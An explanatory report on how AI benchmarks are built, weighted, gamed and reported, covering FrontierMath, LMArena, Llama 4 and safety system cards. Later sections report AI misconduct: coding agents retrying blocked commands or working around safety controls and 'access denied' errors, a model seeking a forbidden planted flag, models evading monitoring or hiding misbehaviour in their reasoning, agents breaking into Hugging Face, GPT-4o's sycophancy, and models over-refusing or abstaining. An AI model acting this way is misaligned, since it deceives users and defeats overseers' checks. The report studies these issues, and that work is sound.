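Benchmark makers also give each subject a weight, often without meaning to. When a benchmark reports the average over all its questions, a subject's weight is its share of the questions. In Humanity's Last Exam, 41% of the questions are on mathematics and 4% are on engineering. A model that improves by 10 percentage points in mathematics gains 4.1 points overall, while the same improvement in engineering adds only 0.4. Even going from zero to a perfect score in engineering would add only 4 points.

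These weights can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A gets 50% in mathematics and 30% in each of the exam's other seven subject groups, while model B gets 30% in mathematics and 40% in each of the others. Model A wins by 38.2% to 35.9%, although B is better in seven of the eight groups. If each group counted equally, B would win by 38.8% to 32.5%.

Other tests of general knowledge are also weighted unevenly. Baack and colleagues report that GPQA Diamond is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. A lab trying to raise its scores on these tests would have good reason to work on science and mathematics. But labs have other reasons to work on these subjects, including that mathematical answers are easy to check automatically, so the weights may have had little effect on their plans.

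Adding answer options also reduces the reward for guessing. MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from MMLU's four to ten, which cut the average score for a blind guess from 0.25 points to 0.1. A guess still scores higher on average than declining to answer.

### What the points stand for

A scoring rule can be fair and still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which Branford and Kraft describe, is a review of 445 benchmarks for which 29 experts assessed papers from leading conferences. About 59% of the benchmarks had no widely accepted definition of what they measured, and 46.6% had no evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

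Many of the weaknesses come from choices that make scoring easy. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching, which accepts a reply only if it matches the answer key, and 40.7% used no other method. About a fifth required replies in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for models to produce.

Questions chosen for convenience can also mislead. AIME, the most widely advertised test of 2025, is a contest without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues warn that success on such questions wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

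The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, although labs often advertise those.

One way to check a test's validity is to see whether its scores rise and fall with those on other tests of the same ability, but not with those on tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach, adapted from psychology, to 56 AI benchmarks. In Bean and colleagues' sample, only 35.2% of papers compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities.

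*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's research centre, reviews about 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024 and sorts the problems into nine groups, including weak validity, commercial incentives and gaming. In one example, a model seemed good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot the tube that doctors insert to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% once researchers removed the images with tubes. In another, researchers asked clinicians which tasks they most wanted AI to do, and found no benchmarks for the most urgent ones.

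The review started from well-known critiques and followed their citations, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. Benchmarks also matter outside the labs because the EU's AI Act relies on them to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

### Effects on training

Eriksson and colleagues write that benchmarks continuously influence how developers train models. Experiments provide good evidence that a scoring rule can change a model's behaviour when developers use it directly as a training reward. Moon describes a study that trained a separate model for each size of penalty for wrong answers. At high penalties, these models did better than one whose answers the researchers filtered by confidence afterwards. A single model trained to adjust to different penalties responded only weakly to them. In another study, models that could earn a reward for abstaining sometimes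 learned to abstain on every question.

A public benchmark affects training less directly. Google and Meta have described choosing training data partly by benchmark scores, so a scoring rule that favours guessing could influence which data they keep. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about the choice of algorithms and designs. Their argument is plausible, but their experiment compared ways of using finished models and didn't train any. Nobody has shown publicly that a particular frontier model guesses more because a popular leaderboard gives no credit for declining to answer.

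Some evidence also suggests that labs have more freedom than the argument implies. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its refusals put it behind o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus guessed much less than GPT-5, although both faced the same popular benchmarks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, which could penalise wrong answers in its own training without waiting for leaderboards to change. Scoring by accuracy alone makes cautious models look worse in public comparisons, but a lab can choose to accept the lower scores.

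## How labs limit the benchmark makers' power

A lab that dislikes a benchmark can leave a low score out of its announcement, pay for the test, try many versions of a model in private before publishing one result, or write its own test.

### Choosing which scores to publish

A lab can leave out a benchmark score without any effort or anyone's permission. Of the 139 model releases from 2025 that Baack and colleagues studied, 27 included no benchmark results, and most of the benchmarks in the rest appeared in only one developer's releases.

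A lab can make its model look better by choosing which test scores to publish. Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 tests, and by luck each scores higher on ten. If each lab publishes only the ten its model won, both announcements will show ten wins out of ten, with accurate scores. Real announcements are rarely that lopsided, probably because readers expect a few familiar tests and would notice if one were missing. Groups that run tests themselves, such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, can also fill in missing scores once a model is on sale.

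Labs also decide how to describe a score. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". GPQA Diamond was designed to provide questions for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of checking a model's answers on subjects the checker doesn't understand. Labs turned it into a general measure of scientific knowledge and reasoning.

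Baack and colleagues conclude that labs use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices". But their evidence comes from announcements, and a lab may keep using a test internally after it stops advertising the result. Selective reporting therefore weakens a benchmark maker's influence on the public more clearly than on engineers.

### Paying for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI began publishing in 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50.

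Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems didn't know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. They received roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem but weren't clearly told who was paying or who would have access. The first version of the FrontierMath paper, in November 2024, didn't mention OpenAI either. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI acknowledged the funding only then, and it explained the terms in January 2025, after people had complained online.

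Epoch AI said it hadn't named OpenAI before the o3 launch because its contract prohibited it. It conceded that it should have refused to sign without the right to tell its contributors. It also disclosed that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. OpenAI staff said the company hadn't used the problems to guide o3's development.

A lab can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. It can run several candidate models on the problems, check the answers against the solutions, and keep the model or settings that did best. Only OpenAI had the material to do this. The held-out set would have offered some protection, but it was unfinished when OpenAI announced its score, so Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result. Branford and Kraft write that this kind of deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", which goes too far, since nobody has shown that OpenAI broke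 its promise.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to customers, and it solved only about 10% of the problems. The earlier figure could still be correct, because the released model was a different version, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and the two tests covered different selections of problems. But the result showed that a benchmark maker who takes a lab's money can still publish a number the lab won't like, provided it keeps the right to run the test.

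Held-out problems also give less protection than the name suggests. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that anyone who tests a model over the internet has to send it the full question. The model's developer could record that question, though the solution stays secret.

In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 even harder problems, to FrontierMath and kept 20 of them as a held-out set. The best model at the time solved about 5% of the tier. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the benchmark.

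By September 2026 Tier 4 was no longer useful for comparing the best models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on it, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI had funded the test and seen part of it, but its access can't explain much of the score. Two of the 43 problems are public, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the other 41, so the model missed at most one of the problems whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen.

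### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

LMArena, which started in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley, and now calls itself Arena, has no answer key. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank players of sports and video games. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that A wins a vote is

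1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a 100-point lead gives the stronger model a 64% chance. A program finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. This is fairer than counting wins, because beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. The ratings can also be used to compare two models that were never matched against each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

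Votes depend on style as well as substance. If voters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model that always writes the longer answer will earn a rating about 70 points higher than it deserves. In 2024 the organisers introduced "style control", which estimates how much the length and formatting of replies affect votes and subtracts that effect from the ratings. Some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted replies, including GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction can also remove credit that a longer reply earned by explaining more, and it doesn't correct for flattery because it measures only length and formatting.

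### Testing many versions in private

Labs could also enter unreleased models under code names, see how voters liked them, and publish only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much this mattered, using data on about 2 million votes (the site calls them battles), 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find the unreleased models, they collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about who had made them.

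Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none.

Trying 27 versions helps even if they are all equally good. Each version's measured rating is its true rating plus some error, because the site has only a limited number of votes. Assume the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The best of the 27 will be less than x standard deviations too high only if all 27 are, and the probability of that is

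Φ(x)^27

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. At x = 1.95, Φ(x) is about 0.974, and 0.974 multiplied by itself 27 times is about one half. So half the time, the best version will look at least 1.95 standard deviations better than it really is. The average is 2.0. With two versions the average is only 0.56, and with ten it is 1.54, so most of the advantage comes from the first few attempts.

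Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same small model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 11 points if they are the usual 95% margins. With that much error, the highest-rated of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high. When the team entered two different versions of a larger model, they received ratings of 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

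Developers also received very different amounts of data from the site. The organisers showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. The organisers had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though they listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as leading academic and non-profit labs combined.

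Data from the site can help a lab write replies that voters like. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of this data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its scores on other tasks hardly improved, so it had mostly learned to do well on this kind of test.

Eight of the 13 people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the project began when they noticed the site was showing their model less often than its rivals. The conflict of interest is a reason to check their figures, which the organisers did.

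### The organisers' reply

Arena disputed most of the findings. It said any developer could test as many versions as it liked, within the site's capacity, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear.

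The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues wrote that testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points in their simulation, but elsewhere they wrote that testing 20 raised it by about 50. The two figures must rest on different assumptions, because 20 attempts must help at least as much as ten. Arena objected that the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It calculated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would produce a gain of about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

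Arena's number is a believable estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high, or a little less after accounting for ties. But some of the versions a lab enters appeal to voters more than others, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Arena considers this advantage harmless because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence works only if the model voters prefer is also the best one for other purposes.

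Some of the other disagreements were smaller than they sounded. Arena disputed the claim that open-source models received only 8.8% of the data, and put the share for open models at 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues' own total is 38.6% when it includes open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training data may be secret. Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the ratings of the two identical models were within each other's margins of error, but a lab that publishes the higher of two such ratings is taking advantage of that error.

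The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public response ignored the problem of labs picking their best result and hiding the others. Arena addressed it in a longer reply, saying that if a lab had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would mark the published rating as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This deals with lucky scores, but labs can still test as many versions as they like and keep the rejected scores secret.

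### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a rating of 1,417 for one of the models, Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. Meta noted in the announcement that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the experimental one, which wrote long, chatty replies full of emojis.

LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles so people could judge the replies themselves, changed its rules, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd. The gap between the two versions, second and 32nd, is some of the best evidence of how far a lab can climb by adapting a model to one leaderboard, although the versions may have differed in more than style.

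Meta denied training its models on test questions. But Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, has conceded that Llama 4's results were "fudged a little bit". He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in the people involved and sidelined the group responsible. The model had also disappointed many users, so the scandal may have been only part of the reason he lost confidence.

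### From Berkeley project to company

LMArena's founders turned the project into a company in April 2025, the same month as the Llama 4 dispute. In May they announced $100 million in funding and promised that LMArena would always be neutral and open. The company raised another $150 million in January 2026, and named the University of California's investment office as one of two lead investors.

Arena now sells evaluations to the labs it ranks. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the company began offering labs and other businesses detailed analysis of their models' performance. Annualized revenue from this service was $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the income may not last. In October 2026 the company raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7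 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Truong and colleagues warn that an organisation that runs a benchmark and also sells services to the companies it tests may come to favour its customers. No evidence has emerged that Arena has changed a ranking for a paying lab, and doing so could destroy the trust that gives its rankings their value. The subtler risk is that Arena will be slow to adopt rules its biggest customers dislike, such as publishing every score from private tests. As a university project, it depended on labs mainly for access to their models, but it now depends on them for much of its income as well.

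### Tests of their own

Labs increasingly write their own tests, which lets them choose the subject, the scoring rule and the publication date. A lab can pick a subject in which its next model will do well, and rivals then have to compete on its terms or ignore the test.

But a lab loses much of this advantage if rivals adopt its test. OpenAI made SimpleQA, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro later answered far more of its questions correctly than OpenAI's GPT-5. A lab also can't always retire a popular test. Other developers kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark.

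A test that stays inside the company carries no such risk, but its results are less convincing. Outsiders can't tell whether the questions suit the lab's own model, so labs still have a reason to report some outside tests.

### Does benchmarking mainly strengthen rich labs?

Branford and Kraft think these practices are symptoms of a larger problem. They argue that benchmarking involves four of the "faces of oppression" described by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. One is exploitation, because researchers everywhere work to improve public scores while rich companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products. Another is marginalisation, because groups without large computers can't compete for top scores, and work on less common languages gets little credit on tests that are mostly in English. Powerlessness applies to researchers who can take part but have no say over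 the rules, and cultural imperialism applies when people treat tests built around Western knowledge as neutral measures of ability.

Branford and Kraft don't think anyone planned the injustice they describe. Most researchers who report a benchmark score are following a reasonable custom, and the harm comes from the combined effect. But Branford and Kraft call the injustice "avoidable" because the largest labs could change the system and choose not to.

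The charge of exploitation fits LMArena's data well, because volunteers wrote the requests and cast the votes, while four large companies received most of the data. The Llama 4 affair also shows that a company can gain an advantage by building and testing dozens of versions, which a small group lacks the resources to do.

Their argument is weaker as a claim about the overall effect of benchmarks, because they don't compare the present system with a realistic alternative. Without shared tests, buyers would depend more on reputation and advertising, which also favour rich companies. A public ranking can help a newcomer prove itself. DeepSeek, for example, was doing well on LMArena before most people outside China had heard of it, although it was already well funded.

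Outside benchmark makers have also embarrassed large labs. LMArena's second test of Maverick damaged Meta's reputation, and Epoch AI published a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI had announced. ARC Prize, using its standard harness, gave GPT-6 Astra a much lower score on ARC-AGI-3 than OpenAI had advertised. In each case the maker could run the test itself, using votes or problems that the lab didn't fully control.

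These cases suggest that rich labs don't completely control benchmarking, though outsiders' power is limited. LMArena, Epoch AI and ARC Prize each corrected or qualified a score that a lab had already chosen to advertise, but none of them could have made the lab publish a score it preferred to leave out.

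## How much safety testing labs report

In 2025, labs almost never advertised safety scores. They did test for safety, and their system cards describe many of the tests. But each company relies mostly on its own tests, so outsiders can seldom tell whose model is safer.

### Safety in release announcements

Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in 2025 release announcements, none of them on bias, harm or safety. For instance, none tested how a model portrays race and gender, or whether it resists prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The researchers acknowledge that developers usually cover safety in system cards, which their study left out.

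The result also depends on what counts as safety. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, classifies SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a test of responsible AI. That broad category includes fairness, privacy and truthfulness as well as safety. By that definition, developers did widely advertise one such test, SimpleQA.

Developers could have chosen from published tests of fairness, bias and toxicity. Cebrian and colleagues found 134 benchmarks in a public registry that came with an open paper, code and data. Of these, 13 targeted fairness or bias and 4 targeted toxicity, together at most 13% of the total. At the same share, up to 29 of the developers' 231 benchmarks would have covered these subjects. The registry favours well-documented projects in English, and the two counts leave out other safety subjects, such as deception.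 Even so, a shortage of published tests can't fully explain why developers highlighted none.

Model announcements can include safety results. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 included a chart of how often Anthropic's models misbehaved, for example by deceiving users or helping them do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released that September, begins by calling the model the most intelligent and best-aligned in the world ("aligned" roughly means that it behaves as its developers intend). It then gives scores on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Both companies evidently think safety helps to sell a model, but Anthropic's chart came from its own assessment rather than a benchmark that rivals also report.

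### The AI Index tables

The AI Index allows a more direct comparison because it checks the same models for both kinds of test. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) listed six capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks, and marked which ones the developers of seven leading models had reported. Stanford HAI did the same a year later with seven newer models, nine capability benchmarks and the same nine responsible-AI benchmarks. The responsible-AI benchmarks include SimpleQA; BBQ, which tests for social bias; and StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists attempts to extract harmful answers.

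| Edition | Capability results reported | Responsible-AI results reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 34 of 42 (81%) | 17 of 63 (27%) |
| 2026 | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Nearly all of the fall from 27% to 8% comes from OpenAI. The 2025 table had two OpenAI models with six results each, while the 2026 table had one, GPT-5.2, with one result. The other developers together had five results in 2025 and four in 2026, including three for Anthropic each year.

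The list may also be out of date. Labs sometimes replace safety tests that have become too easy for their models, and a lab that moves to a harder test loses its tick for the old one. The 2026 table is probably also incomplete. It has no tick for Gemini 3 on SimpleQA, although Google quoted a SimpleQA accuracy score when it announced the model, possibly from a revised version of the test.

These problems affect the trend more than they affect the gap between the two kinds of test. Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI each had at most one responsible-AI result in either year. A lack of responsible-AI results doesn't always mean a company neglects safety in particular, since xAI's Grok 4.1 had no capability results either. But Google's Gemini 3 had results for eight of the nine capability tests and none for responsible AI.

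Stanford HAI cautions that labs may not be ignoring responsible AI, because they run internal tests and pay people to attack their models. But they rarely publish the results on a common set of benchmarks. Outside evaluators do little to fill this gap, because most of their rankings cover reasoning, coding, mathematics or images. Companies have also become less open in general since 2024. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers training data and computing as well as risks, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

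### What developers and outsiders report

Anka Reuel, who wrote the 2025 Index chapter, also led a larger study that was not limited to a fixed list of benchmarks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources. The researchers checked both groups for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

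Each subject gets a score from 0 to 3. On bias, for example, a report gets a 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, a 1 if it only says the developer checks for bias, a 2 if it gives a score on a named bias benchmark, and a 3 if it also explains the method well enough for readers to interpret the result. The scale measures how much a report discloses, so a report on a badly designed test can still get a 3.

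Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between companies and countries, outsiders gave more detail on all seven subjects. But the two averages aren't quite comparable, because the researchers found many of the outside studies by searching for evaluations of a particular subject. A study of bias was therefore almost certain to score well on bias, while a developer got a 0 for every subject it left out. The developers' average is also uncertain, because the quarterly averages for the 186 reports issued with new models work out to about 0.56. The 0.77 may include reports that developers published later.

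Sensitive content was the best-covered subject. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the work of labelling and moderation. Outsiders can't easily fill that gap, because they don't know whom a company employs or on what terms. Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Companies had reported it before, so a lack of methods can't fully explain the drop. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting on bias, though it wasn't steady. The average for the third quarter of 2025, based on 11 models, was the highest since early 2023.

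Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, though these averages can be misleading. Anthropic did about as well as OpenAI on sensitive content, but got a 0 for both environmental costs and labour. The study also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, because these dealt with other risks, such as biological weapons. It therefore provides little information about the dangers that Anthropic and OpenAI focus much of their testing on.

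The researchers also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models. One said that bias received reasonable attention but was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Both comments suggest that companies know more than they publish. But the first interviewee also said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell a product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation, which suggests that companies never run some tests. Ten interviews are too few to show whether companies more often withhold results or skip the tests.

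### Two system cards from September 2026

System cards contain far more about safety than the announcements do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) has about 125 pages on risks, safeguards and alignment, and 40 on general capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later. They cover several of the same subjects:

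| Subject | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Difficult conversations based on real use of its products | Single requests and longer conversations, based on its usage policy |
| Prompt injection | Its own automated attacker, and 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan | Tests in coding, computer use and web browsing, and an outside benchmark |
| Honesty | False claims about coding work, and failure to admit that a search tool is missing | Factual questions, and MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
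| Unauthorised actions | Blocked commands, warnings and planted temptations, and simulated coding work | An automated audit of behaviour, and monitoring of use inside the company |

Companies designed many of these tests themselves. Anthropic also ran BBQ, the bias test from researchers at New York University, and had METR test the model, but it ran most of its evaluations in-house.

OpenAI built one of its new tests around Auto-review, a system in which a second model inspects risky commands from a coding agent and blocks the unsafe ones. Each trial starts after Auto-review blocks a command. The agent may stop or look for a safer method, but it fails if it tries a similar command again or exploits a fault in the system. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in 5% of trials at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never failed. In a related test, the agent met an obstacle such as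 an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. OpenAI created both tests after it finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained the model on them.

The companies also published unfavourable results about their models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and was less honest under pressure. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitoring when told to. Publishing such findings suggests that neither company uses system cards only as advertising.

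### Can anyone compare the results?

Anthropic and OpenAI both looked for misbehaviour by their coding agents on internal work. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or started other agents without permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported about 53% fewer serious warnings than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's figure is a rate in real use, while OpenAI's is an improvement over an older model in a simulation. The companies also used different monitors and definitions of misbehaviour, so readers can't tell from these figures which company's agent is safer.

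Even one company's results can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns readers not to compare the scores in the Astra card directly with those in older cards, because its policies, graders and data have changed. It has also replaced some tests that became too easy, including two for prompt injection. It built its main benchmark for harmful requests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so a rival's model could score higher partly because OpenAI didn't choose the cases based on that model's failures.

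Companies' scores on the same benchmark aren't always comparable. Both companies ran HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, because longer answers have more chances to earn marks. This lowered Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. A company that published the unadjusted score could look 3.5 points better with the same answers.

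Both companies also used ExploitGym, an academic test in which a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Anthropic used it to measure Mythos 5.1's hacking ability, while OpenAI adapted it for one of its alignment tests. OpenAI took the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the testing system itself, where a well-behaved model shouldn't look. GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to get that flag in 55.4% of trials, and Astra made none.

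Reported attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. On Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. A company that reported single attempts could appear about 14 times safer with an equally vulnerable model. This calculation is rough because real attempts vary in difficulty, but it shows why comparing labs requires shared testing rules as well as a shared set of attacks.

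### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and got them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

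OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It initially said that several changes had together made the model more sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened an older one that limited sycophancy.

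OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, even though the company's guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anthropic researchers had published tests for sycophancy as early as 2022. OpenAI's safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while its tests for deception and hallucination mainly tracked progress. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing test with OpenAI's public promises of "rigorous measurement" of risks.

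The model did well on the standard evaluations OpenAI did run, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went by the test results and released it. A bad score on a sycophancy test might have changed that decision, but it's less clear that any of the published tests would have produced one. The early ones mainly checked whether a model changed its opinions or answers to suit the user, and the update's faults went beyond that.

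In this case, published tests existed and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it hadn't made that work part of its launch decisions. A lack of benchmarks or interest therefore doesn't easily explain what happened. A more popular public benchmark might have prompted OpenAI to do so sooner, but it could have added its own test at any time, without waiting for other companies to agree on one.

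Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and user tests looked good. OpenAI has since changed some of its practices. The Astra card reports a test of emotional reliance, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model, and OpenAI now has alignment tests that can stop it from giving its own staff access to a model like Astra. It introduced the alignment tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, so they may have had little to do with the sycophancy episode.

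## Why safety is hard to rank, and what safety benchmarks achieved

Labs have many safety benchmarks to choose from. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210. But models are harder to rank by safety than by skill at mathematics, where experts mostly agree on the answers and nobody is trying to make the model fail.

### What counts as a safe answer

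Whether an answer is safe can depend on who asks. A plan for a week-long fast might suit one adult but endanger another who has diabetes. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested whether models adjust their answers to the user. The highest safety score was 63.8%, and models that scored better on safety tended to score worse on helpfulness.

Researchers generally measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful requests, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), though some now also look at whether the reply is helpful. A model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would get a perfect score on a test that only counts refusals.

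Something similar can happen with subtler scoring rules. R-Judge shows a model 571 records of what AI agents did and asks which ones were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1. Its precision is 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 21 models scored lower than this program, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

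A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm asks AI agents to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud, and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared. On R-Judge, the same model labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe.

A perfect safety score may come from a company's filters rather than its model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the maximum score of 1.00, entirely because the companies' filters blocked the prompts before either model received them. Such filters protect the public, but a buyer can't tell from the score how the models would respond to a prompt that got through.

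### Attackers, secrets and models that notice

Most capability tests don't change, but people who want to misuse a model keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 22 models refused every request under one well-known role-play jailbreak, but no model had a perfect score when they averaged the results over three jailbreaks.

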